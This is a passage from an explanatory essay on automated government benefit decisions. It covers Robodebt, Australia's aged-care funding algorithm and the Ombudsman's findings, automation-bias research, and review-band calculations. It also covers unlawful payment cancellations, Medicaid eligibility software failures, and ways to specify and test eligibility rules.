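An audit works only if the auditors collect their own evidence. An auditor who checked only whether Robodebt's software had divided correctly would have found almost nothing wrong. To find the errors, they would have needed each person's fortnightly pay, which meant contacting the employer. If each check takes a working day, 400 checks will occupy two officials for most of a year. An audit also corrects only the cases in its sample, so people still need a way to appeal.

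### Paying until the appeal is decided

If payments stop during an appeal, people who were wrongly cut off have to live without money they are owed. If payments continue, the agency overpays those who lose, and it may never get the money back. Let p be the chance that the cut was wrong, q the share of an overpayment that the agency never recovers, and k how much worse it is for a claimant to go without a sum than for the public to lose it. Continuing to pay is then better when

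p·k > (1 − p)·q

With k = 4 and no recovery (q = 1), payments should continue if p exceeds 20%. If the agency recovers half, the threshold falls to 11%. Each year from 2020–21 to 2023–24, the Australian tribunal changed between 23% and 49% of the payment decisions it reviewed at the first stage, so on those figures payments should continue. The right k depends on the benefit. It is smaller for cash, because an agency can pay cash back later, but the agency can't make up in March for the mornings of help Dearmore missed in January.

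An objection to guaranteed payment is that it attracts hopeless appeals. Suppose 60 people appeal now, 50 of whom had their benefits wrongly cut, and the guarantee brings in 500 more whose benefits were rightly cut. The share of appellants with a good case drops from 83% to 9%, which is below both thresholds. With a benefit of 100 a week and a wait of 15 weeks, the agency would overpay the 510 people with no case a total of 765,000. A five-week wait would reduce that to 255,000 and make hopeless appeals less attractive, so the money might be better spent on faster hearings than on stricter rules about who keeps their payments. Claimants need to know that they may have to repay, or the guarantee will leave some of them with a debt they did not expect.

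Arkansas law already guaranteed that benefits would continue during an appeal, but the software cut them by default. A safer specification would delay every cut until the appeal deadline has passed, and a recorded appeal would automatically block the cut until an official confirms the outcome. For debts, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that Services Australia stop recovery during a dispute unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. If the debt is real, this does little more than delay the agency's recovery of the money.

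### Making the agency prove the debt

When evidence is missing, the party with the burden of proof loses. Under Robodebt, recipients carried that burden, so a missing payslip counted against them. If the agency carried it instead, it could not establish a debt without the payslip, and some people who did hide income would keep the money.

That drawback is easier to accept for old debts than for new claims. Someone applying today can reasonably be expected to show last week's payslip. The agency is better placed to find evidence of earnings from a fortnight five years ago, because it can require records from employers and could have asked for them sooner. If it had to prove each debt, it would also have to be selective, since it couldn't afford to gather proof for 866,857 discrepancies. It would probably return to pursuing the largest ones, as it did before 2015. The Commission's proposal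 to restore a six-year limit on recovering debts would also help, by ending cases in which nobody can find the evidence.

The burden of proof could also fall too heavily on the agency. Matthew Chaplin, a casual worker who had received youth allowance, argued that his income could not count if the department couldn't establish which fortnight he had earned it in, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*. On that reading, someone with poor records could keep more benefit than an otherwise identical worker with good ones. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously preferred the department's reading of the law. An agency that has to prove a debt can still use an estimate if it has evidence that the estimate fits the person, such as an employer's confirmation of steady shifts.

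### Showing the numbers

A useful notice for Rosa would read: "Your employer reported 205 for this week. The limit is 200, so you are 5 over." She could then see that the 205 included a refunded bus fare. Dearmore's notice would have listed 143 hours, 103 hours and the tasks for which the state had reduced the time.

Explaining decisions clearly may also prevent weak appeals. The Ombudsman noted that a fair number of people withdrew their citizenship appeals after the immigration department explained its decision in more detail.

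Some people, though, will use the numbers to cheat. Rosa can't easily change what her employer reports, but Walter, who learns that a 4 for moving in bed would get him 9 more hours a week, may report more difficulty next time. He may be exaggerating or answering accurately for the first time, and a carer's daily notes could help the nurse tell which. Suppose that clearer notices raise the share of wrong decisions that people appeal from 5% to 20%. In the invented caseload, that corrects 135 more decisions. If a wrongful denial is four times as bad as a wrongful award, the notices are worth having unless they lead to more than 540 extra wrongful awards.

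Secrecy is easier to defend for a risk score's cut-off, because people who knew how to stay below it could avoid investigation. Even then, the agency can keep the score secret and still disclose every fact it bases the final decision on.

### Applying a ruling to everyone it fits

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 wrong decisions share a single cause, as Robodebt's errors did, and the other 400 are unrelated mistakes. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the agency can find all 600 once someone successfully appeals one of them.

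| Design (invented figures) | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|
| 5% appeal, and each win affects one person | 45 |
| 20% appeal, and each win affects one person | 180 |
| 5% appeal, and the shared ground applies to all 600 | 618 |
| 20% appeal, and the shared ground applies to all 600 | 672 |

Extending one successful ground does far more than quadrupling the number of appeals. It also helps people who never opened the letter.

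But the first tribunal to rule may be wrong. In August 2024, the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating apportioned debts, and the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation. The High Court later sided with the department in Chaplin's case, although the department's response had looked like Robodebt again. If agencies had to apply every ruling at once, they could therefore spread an error as widely as a correction. A better rule would give the agency a short deadline either to apply the ruling to everyone it fits or to appeal, and would suspend similar debts in the meantime. Under that rule, the department would have had to defend averaging in public in 2017.

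Reopening old cases can cost more than the debts are worth. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* puts the median affected debt at A$330 and the average age of the debts at 19 years. The government assigned 150 staff to them, at about A$17.6 million a year. It now offers one-off payments of up to A$600 for each eligible debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*. The maximum is nearly twice the median debt, and people don't have to search for payslips again. But they have to apply, so those who have moved or stopped reading letters from Centrelink may miss out again.

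## Human review and the power to override

If an official can correct a wrong decision before it takes effect, nobody has to appeal it. Since November 2025, an algorithm has assigned older people who qualify for Australia's new home-care programme, Support at Home, to one of eight funding levels. The assessor who visits or phones the person and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool is best placed to correct a mistake. But assessors have no power to change the level, even if it seems clinically wrong, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Nurses in Arkansas lost much the same power in 2016.

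### How the tool sets a funding level

The Aged Care Rules 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) set out most of the calculation. The algorithm adds up two scores. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48 and covers mobility and everyday tasks. People who need less help score higher. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36 and reflects how far the person's needs are already met. The algorithm also uses "compounding factors", which include answers about cognition, continence, mental health, frailty and carers. If these factors together indicate significantly higher needs than those of people with similar scores, the person moves up one level.

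The table combines these rules with the quarterly budgets that apply from October 2026, which are listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home aged care nurses’ award wage increase*.

| Functional independence score | Needs met score | Without significant compounding factors | With significant compounding factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1, A$2,758 | Level 2, A$4,121 |
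| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2, A$4,121 | Level 3, A$5,645 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3, A$5,645 | Level 4, A$7,632 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4, A$7,632 | Level 5, A$10,202 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5, A$10,202 | Level 6, A$12,365 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6, A$12,365 | Level 7, A$14,944 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7, A$14,944 | Level 8, A$20,074 |

People who score 35 to 41 for functional independence reach level 1 only if their needs met score is 30 or less and they have significant compounding factors. Other people in that range, and everyone above it, go to a more basic programme.

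Joyce, a hypothetical applicant, has significant compounding factors and a needs met score of 20. She is on level 5 if her functional independence score is 25, but a score of 24 puts her on level 8 and nearly doubles her budget, adding more than A$39,000 a year. Crossing this cut-off moves a person at least two levels, whatever their other answers.

Replacing four levels with eight reduced the largest gap between neighbouring levels from about A$22,700 a year under the old programme to just under A$20,000 at launch, according to figures in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025). Most of the other new gaps were less than half that size. But adding levels does little for borderline claimants if the cut-offs skip over them. One point on Joyce's score was worth about A$38,400 at launch prices because it skipped two levels.

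The rules also set no numerical threshold for when compounding factors become "significant", although for someone with Joyce's needs met score and a functional score of 24, that judgement makes a difference of A$5,129 a quarter. The same rules cite a University of Wollongong study as the basis for this judgement in nursing homes, but cite no such study for home care.

A separate algorithm decides how long people wait for their funding. It adds up points for circumstances such as living alone or having a cognitive impairment. Under the original rules, someone with four points has high priority and someone with three has medium priority, for which the target wait is four times as long. "Lives alone" can be as vague as "extensive assistance". For example, it may be unclear whether someone lives alone if their son stays four nights a week.

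### What the Ombudsman found

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* (2025) found that the guidance allowed assessors to override the algorithm in May 2025 but expressly forbade it by November. Providers and assessors said they had heard about the change only a few days before the launch. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reported that health officials later acknowledged they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

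Liao counts 989 requests for review since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of the two combined. Most of the others ended because the applicant withdrew or had no legal standing. As with other appeals, the 59% is not an error rate, and some changes may have come from correcting an answer and running the same algorithm again.

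In findings published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a way to have them reviewed, and publish the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department had released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

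The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or estimate how many people it had put on the wrong level. His findings are about safeguards, so someone could accept all of them and still believe that the algorithm is usually right. But the department had little evidence for that belief. It cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing the questions also couldn't show whether 25 was a sensible cut-off.

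The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and co-payments, among the features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline".

### The case for consistency

The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations. It did not accept the most important, which was to let the officials who formally make these decisions override results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department argues that aged-care money is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently.

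Assessors would probably use an override mostly to raise levels, because they meet the person who wants more help but not the people further down the queue. The average gap between neighbouring levels is about A$9,900 a year, so moving 10,000 people up one level could add about A$99 million a year to budgets. With fixed funding, other people would wait longer. Some assessors would also be more generous than others, as the disability examiners were.

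But as in Arkansas, a formula treats people equally only if assessors record the same answers, and a one-point disagreement about Joyce would move her three levels. Banning overrides also gives assessors a reason to adjust the answers. An assessor who thinks Joyce belongs on level 8 can rescore a doubtful item to bring her total down to 24. The department's records would then show no disagreement with the algorithm, so the department would lose evidence that could reveal a badly placed cut-off.

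Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment (The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026)). But collecting answers doesn't give anyone the power to stop a bad result, so calling it oversight is a stretch. He also said the median wait for an assessment had fallen below a month, from as long as ten months under the old system. That compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits before. The average wait was 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the tool became mandatory, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Even if waits have fallen, letting officials correct a minority of results needn't slow down the rest.

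From 11 January 2027, the government will offer an escalation route for people whose complex conditions the tool can't properly assess. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable, a department official can accept the advice and allow what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". This should help some people with rare or fast-moving illnesses. In June, the government had already created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were.

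As Rae described it, though, the route won't do much for borderline claimants like Joyce. Her needs may be ordinary, and the tool may suit her well apart from one doubtful answer. An opposition bill before the Senate would help her more, because it would let qualified assessors vary the result and give anyone assessed since the launch a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

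### Whether officials catch mistakes

An override is useful only if officials can tell which results to reject. Researchers have worried for decades about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, which would lead people to follow an algorithm more often than a human expert. Participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw conflicting evidence alongside a prediction of the teachers' performance, which came from an algorithm for some participants and a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

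The second experiment found a different bias, with participants more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this bias, possibly because the childcare scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

These results are less reassuring than they appear, because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. How people respond to a single imaginary contract is also weak evidence of how an official treats a file after reviewing dozens of others that day.

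*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. Their oversight therefore did not prevent discrimination.

Evidence from real offices is mixed. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. It seems unlikely that the software, which used a short questionnaire to sort everyone into three groups, was right nearly every time, but a low override rate, like a low appeal rate, does not rule that out.

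Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at overriding errors. They used a risk score to help decide which hotline calls to investigate, but a technical fault sometimes made the score wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had not been told about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit.

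Access to separate evidence may explain much of the difference. An official who sees only a score and a summary has nothing to check them against. Australia's assessors are closer to the Allegheny staff because they have talked to the person they are assessing, so their overrides have a better chance of working than most.

### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the requirement then makes things worse because a government can justify using a faulty system by pointing to the official who was supposed to catch its errors. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

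Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case.

His argument is fairly strong in Australia's case, where the minister cited human oversight that couldn't change anything. But it is a reason not to rely on overrides to make a bad system acceptable, rather than a reason to forbid them. An assessor who corrects a third of the tool's mistakes spares the people affected an appeal, which is an improvement as long as she introduces fewer mistakes than she corrects.

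The department could estimate how often the algorithm is wrong by checking a random sample of cases. Assessors would record the level they would choose before seeing the algorithm's result, and an independent clinician would review the cases where the two differ, without knowing which answer was the algorithm's. The clinician should also review some cases where they agree, to catch mistakes that the assessor and the algorithm share. The government expects about half a million assessments this year, so a 1% sample would include about 5,000. The Ombudsman's investigation did not attempt such an estimate, and the department could begin without any change in the law.

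### How wide a review band should be

A review band sends only the cases close to a cut-off for human review, since an agency can't re-examine every case or rely on officials to notice all the doubtful ones. Mississippi uses a simple band for home care, in which a score of 45 to 49, just short of the required 50, prompts a further review.

The right width depends on what a review costs and how much harm it prevents. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, H the harm if it is, r the share of errors that reviewers fix, and c the cost of a review. A review is worth doing when

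p·r·H > c, or p > c/(rH)

Suppose a review costs 200, a wrongful denial does 10,000 worth of harm, and reviewers fix 80% of errors. A review is then worth its cost if the chance that the denial is wrong is at least 200/(0.8 × 10,000), or 2.5%. If errors are normally distributed, that chance falls to 2.5% at 1.96 standard deviations from the eligibility line, so the agency should review denials within about two standard deviations of the line.

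In the earlier invented example, people qualified for care with 20 points, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each one-point band near the line contained 6% of claimants. The agency should therefore review anyone refused with a score above about 17.1. It would review 176 of every 1,000 claimants, at a cost of about 35,000. The review band would contain 35 of the 36 wrongful denials, and reviewers would fix 28 of them, preventing 280,000 worth of harm. An agency with half the staff could halve the width of the band and still include 78% of the wrongful denials.

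The band can be asymmetrical. If a wrongful award is a quarter as harmful as a wrongful denial, the threshold above the line is 10%, and the agency should review awards only up to about 21.9 points. Mississippi's five-point band is entirely below the line, which makes sense for a state that mainly wants to avoid wrongful denials. Whether five points is enough depends on how much the state's scores vary. The band includes nearly all wrongful denials if the standard deviation is 2.5 points, but only about half of them if it is 10 points.

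Reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the value of review. Suppose they wrongly overturn 5% of correct refusals, and each wrongful award does 2,500 worth of harm. The threshold then rises from 2.5% to 4%, and the band below the line narrows to 1.75 standard deviations. If reviewers make enough mistakes, reviewing even a narrow band isn't worthwhile. The agency therefore needs to measure reviewers' error rate as well as the system's.

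Australia's funding levels show why the review band shouldn't be the same width at every cut-off. If harm is measured as a year's lost funding and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for reviewing someone who could move from level 1 to level 2 is about 4.6%, and the band should extend 1.7 standard deviations from the cut-off. For Joyce, who could move from level 5 to level 8, the threshold is about 0.6%, and the band should extend 2.5 standard deviations. The government could use such a band to trigger its escalation route, so that Joyce wouldn't have to depend on her assessor deciding that the tool was unsuitable.

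### The new edges

One objection is that a band replaces one arbitrary line with two. Someone who scores 17.2 gets a review and someone who scores 17.0 doesn't, although the same nurse could easily have given either of them the other's score.

A review band around the cut-off has edges of its own, but much less depends on which side of them a person falls. An error at the original cut-off can leave someone without care, while a person just below the band misses only a review that would have had roughly a 2% chance of changing the result. The agency sets the band's width so that the expected benefit of a review at the edge equals its cost, which means reviewing a case there makes almost no difference overall. But people just above the cut-off would otherwise get their benefit straight away, and a slow review could leave them without it for months, so the agency should start paying them while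 it checks.

More seriously, a band around the recorded value can miss errors as large as Robodebt's. If an assessment tool underrates everyone with a particular illness by ten points, most of them will score well outside the band. An agency that relied on the band alone would treat those cases as its safest decisions. Officials therefore still need the power to override decisions outside the band, and claimants need to be able to request a review whatever their score.

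## Writing eligibility rules that a machine can apply lawfully

An official can depart from a rule only if the software waits for a decision. In April 2022, Australia's parliament let officials choose whether to cancel certain unemployment payments, but the software kept cancelling them automatically for more than two years.

A statute usually becomes a program in several steps. Policy staff write guidance on it, analysts turn the guidance into "business rules" such as "if earnings exceed 200, stop payment", and programmers write code from those rules. Each group works mainly from the previous group's document, so a mistake in the guidance can pass every later check.

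Suppose a law lets an agency stop a benefit if the claimant misses an appointment, unless the claimant was ill. A programmer working from a summary might write "if appointment missed, stop payment", which removes the agency's discretion and drops the exception for illness. A tick-box for illness restores the exception, unless the program treats an empty box as "not ill". If parliament later extends the exception to people with a sick child, the program will be wrong until someone updates it.

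### When "must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job searches and other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia applies the penalties. People who collect five demerits enter a "penalty zone" if an assessment finds them capable of meeting their requirements. Their first failure in the zone costs them one week's payment, and the second costs them two. The third cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

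Until 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. An officer judged the excuse and recorded the failure, and the software then cancelled the payment. On 8 April 2022, the wording of the law changed from "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. Someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up that afternoon may have no reasonable excuse, but that hardly justifies taking a month's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software did not allow for this second decision and that officers did not make it.

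DEWR had believed that the amendment only supported existing practice. The bill's memorandum partly supported this view, but also said officials could spare people a penalty that was "not the appropriate response". DEWR's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia noticed the change in a draft and said it was "critically important" to discuss it. After a meeting in April 2021, Services Australia accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change.

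Testing didn't reveal the problem because DEWR checked the software against its business rules, which were out of date too. Outside lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR had their draft advice by March 2024 but didn't pause the cancellations until 4 July.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people were 46% of those affected, but about 16% of people using the employment service. The software cancelled everyone's payment in the same way, so the disparity probably arose earlier, when employment providers recorded demerits and officers judged excuses.

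DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received an average of about A$1,445. If each recommendation was for a different person, DEWR found that two-thirds of the people affected should have kept their payments.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair because people had to find old evidence, in some cases more than three years after the cancellation, to correct the government's mistake. Nobody can reliably reconstruct what an officer would have decided at the time, so DEWR cannot reliably tell who would have lost the payment anyway and therefore lost no money through the error. The agencies created that uncertainty by skipping the decision, which is a good reason to resolve it in the claimant's favour. DEWR's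 *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department.

The government has since announced A$44 million to repair the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers, as The Point (2026) reported. The consulting firm Deloitte compared the framework with systems in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which relied heavily on automation, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

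### Medicaid categories that the software missed

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, has more than 40 eligibility categories, each with its own conditions. Someone who no longer qualifies under one may still qualify under another, so the state has to check the others before it ends their coverage.

Michael Hill qualified as a disabled adult child, a category for people who became disabled before age 22 and later lost Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit. The state ignores their Social Security income. In January 2019, it moved Hill's record into new software, TEDS, which put him in a different category for former SSI recipients. That category ignores only certain increases in Social Security, so TEDS found his income too high and started to end his coverage. The notice said the state had considered him "for different kinds of coverage", and his sister believed it had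 checked the right one. The state didn't put him back in the correct category until April 2020, after lawyers helped him.

The state argued in court that TEDS was designed to test every category, and blamed wrong results on inaccurate data, staff errors and other defects. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected that defence in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). The state had not reliably loaded data showing who had once received SSI, and its questionnaires didn't ask about this until September 2023. Without that information, a program can only find a person ineligible for a category that depends on it.

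Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, was still receiving SSI, which was enough to qualify her. The questionnaire didn't ask about it, so she wrote about her illness in the margin. She lost her coverage for two months and avoided treatment she couldn't afford. The state merged DiJuana Davis's family record with that of another family with the same case number and sent her letters to the wrong address. When nobody answered them, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children, and she could not have an operation the state had already approved.

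Between March 2019 and October 2022, people filed 88,604 appeals on time, and the state resolved about 84% of them in the person's favour without a hearing. The 84% is not an error rate, because some of these people had probably just sent in missing papers.

The court found violations of Medicaid law, constitutional due process and disability law, but the plaintiffs lost on several other points. A month later, Judge Crenshaw (2024) clarified that the ruling was not a final judgment because the parties still had to complete mediation.

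In July 2026, KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* described a similar failure in another system run by Deloitte, which also built TEDS. Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease, applied for a programme for disabled people who work. Michigan should have counted only half her earnings, but its system did not register her disability and found that she earned too much. She paid for her own medicines until the state approved her in January 2026.

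If the income limit is L and the program counts half of a disabled person's earnings, her real cut-off is 2L. If her disability record is missing, the program applies L instead and wrongly refuses her when she earns between L and 2L. For example, if the limit were 2,000 a month, a disabled woman with a missing record who earned 2,500 would be refused, even though she was 1,500 below her real cut-off of 4,000. A review of only the cases close to the 2,000 limit would miss hers.

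Michigan also enrolled some disabled people in Plan First, which covers only family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025, the software has had to test all other options before approving Plan First. The state says it did not make this change to correct an error, and Deloitte says it found no anomalies that routinely denied disabled people Medicaid. KFF Health News relied on individual cases, emails and records rather than a random sample, so its reporting can't show how common the errors are. But the order of the tests matters, because software that stops at the first category that fits may give someone a much smaller benefit than they qualify for.

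### Specifying one rule

Suppose that under section 4 of an invented Carers Act, an agency pays 80 a week to anyone who cares for a severely disabled person for at least 35 hours a week and earns no more than 200 a week. The agency may keep paying someone whose earnings temporarily go over the limit. Imran, a claimant, looks after his mother and works part-time in a shop.

The specification should first name the legal source of every condition. If a programmer has added a check that Imran lives with his mother, section 4 will contain no source for it, and the check should be removed. Naming sources also lets notices cite the right provision, whereas TennCare sent more than 179,000 people notices that cited a 95-page set of rules. When parliament amends a section, the list of sources shows which parts of the program to re-examine. In Australia, it would have identified the automatic cancellation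 as one of those parts when the law was amended to say "may".

Every number also needs a unit and a period. Imran earns a steady 860 a month. Dividing by four gives 215 a week, which is over the limit, but multiplying by 12 and dividing by 52 gives 198.46, which is under it. The second method is right for steady pay, but if his hours vary, the agency needs his actual earnings for each week. TennCare's website put a dollar sign in front of a man's weekly work hours. For another type of cancellation, Australia's software counted 28 days from the wrong notice, giving people two fewer days to respond.

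Each condition needs three possible results: met, not met, and not enough evidence to decide. When a rule joins conditions with "and", one definite failure justifies a refusal even if other answers are missing. When a rule offers alternatives, such as the Medicaid categories, definitely meeting one is enough to approve the claim, and the agency can refuse only if the claimant definitely fails them all. Missing evidence often makes no difference. If Imran has lost a payslip but his other records put his earnings between 150 and 180, he meets the condition. If they put his earnings between 190 and 210, the agency needs the payslip.

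The specification must also cover payments in the meantime. If the agency always kept paying while a case was uncertain, some people would gain by never answering. The agency could keep paying existing recipients while it tries a second way of reaching them, then have an official decide on the available evidence by a fixed date. Under this procedure, Davis's family might at least have received a phone call.

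The specification should list likely grounds for using the discretion to keep paying someone over the limit, such as a one-off bonus or covering for a sick colleague, and leave space for others, because a closed list would turn the discretion into a fixed rule. The program can work out that Imran is over the limit, but it should be unable to stop his allowance until an official has recorded a reason. Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a human, rather than a machine, must exercise every discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice.

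### Testing the rule before use

The tests should include cases just either side of each cut-off and cases with missing facts.

| Claimant (invented) | Hours of care | Weekly earnings | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already receiving the allowance | 35 | 200.00 | Pay |
| Already receiving the allowance | 35 | 200.01 | Official decides whether to keep paying |
| New | 35 | 200.01 | Refuse |
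| New | 34.5 | 150 | Refuse |
| New | 35 | Between 190 and 210 | Ask for a payslip |
| New | Unknown | 150 | Ask about hours |
| New | Unknown | 320 | Refuse |

A program that checks for "less than 200" where the Act specifies "no more than 200" will fail a test at exactly 200. Someone should work out the correct test results from the Act without looking at the business rules, or the tests will repeat any mistake in those rules.

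If a rule has ten conditions and each is tested just below, at and just above its cut-off, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations to test. Testing only the combinations within each pair of conditions takes at most 405 cases (45 pairs × 9 combinations) and finds any fault that depends on just two conditions. Noon's refusal was a fault of this kind, since it depended on her disability and her earnings together.

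The agency should then run the draft rule on past cases and have someone explain every result that differs from the original decision. Before a new formula took effect in Missouri, drafts of it showed how many people it might cut off. If a fault affects one case in 500, a random sample of about 1,500 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected.

Testing against past cases misses some errors. Caudill's file would have looked complete because nobody had asked her about SSI. In Australia, the software's results would have matched earlier cancellations perfectly, since officials had correctly followed the old law then. Only rereading the statute could have revealed the software's mistake.

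The agency also needs to repeat the tests after every change. When DEWR repaired two early faults in the Australian system, it created a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

### Programming languages for law

Catala, a programming language developed at the French research institute Inria, is designed to make software that applies the law easier to check. Programmers put each passage of the statute next to the code that implements it, so they can review both with a lawyer. Like most statutes, Catala programs set out a general rule followed by exceptions. If two exceptions conflict and the programmer hasn't specified which takes priority, the program reports an error instead of choosing one. When Catala's developers used it to write out the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

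In Australia, this layout would have put the word "may" directly above an instruction to cancel automatically. A lawyer would have had a good chance of seeing the contradiction if someone had updated the statute's text in the file.

Catala would have been much less useful in Tennessee. If the step that loads the data records a missing SSI history as "no", the program receives a false input that no programming language can detect. Catala also cannot settle what "severely disabled" means or whether Imran's extra shifts are temporary. A programmer who has to choose a meaning to finish the code is making policy. Putting the choice next to the statute at least lets other people see it and object.

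Some governments have tried drafting rules and code together, an approach known as "rules as code". This can reveal gaps in the rules while the legislature can still fix them. But drafters may prefer conditions that are easy to program, such as a fixed number of hours, over ones that fit the purpose of the benefit.

### Changing the rule itself

Even perfect code would withdraw Imran's whole allowance of 80 if he earned a penny over 200, unless an official intervened. The legislature could replace this cliff with a taper that withdraws 50 for every 100 he earns above 200, so that the allowance reaches zero when he earns 360. This would cost more because people who earn between 200 and 360 would receive something, and the agency would need accurate earnings for all of them. Tapers can also add up, so if Imran loses 50 from this allowance, 50 from another benefit and 20 in tax for every extra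 100 he earns, he ends up 20 worse off.

A grace period is better suited to earnings that occasionally go over the limit. Suppose Imran has a 10% chance of earning more than 200 in any week, independently of other weeks. He then has a 99.6% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a year. If the allowance stops only in the fourth consecutive week over the limit, his chance of losing it during the year falls to about 0.4%. Real earnings are less independent, since a shop may need him for all of December. The grace period costs three extra payments, or 240 in total, for each person whose earnings have risen permanently. The fourth week is also a new cut-off, which someone could avoid by working less every fourth week.

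A hardship clause lets officials depart from the rule in cases its drafters did not foresee. If 2% of 100,000 claimants ask for an exception each year and each request costs 200 to examine, the agency spends 400,000 a year, plus whatever it pays out. Different officials will treat similar requests differently, and people who don't know about the clause won't ask. A clause therefore works best for rare cases. If officials keep granting exceptions for the same reason, the legislature should add that reason to the rule.

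### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible, and public authorities must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

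The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably apply to the Dutch risk model but not to a system like Robodebt or the Arkansas formula. The EU's data protection law applies whatever the technology. Since 2018, it has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects, although national law can allow them with safeguards.

In 2020, the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law it had passed in 2005. In 2024, the government published a draft bill that would give officials and courts more room to consider proportionality even when a statute seems to leave no choice. If such a provision had existed in 2012, the Council of State would have found it harder to uphold the all-or-nothing rule.

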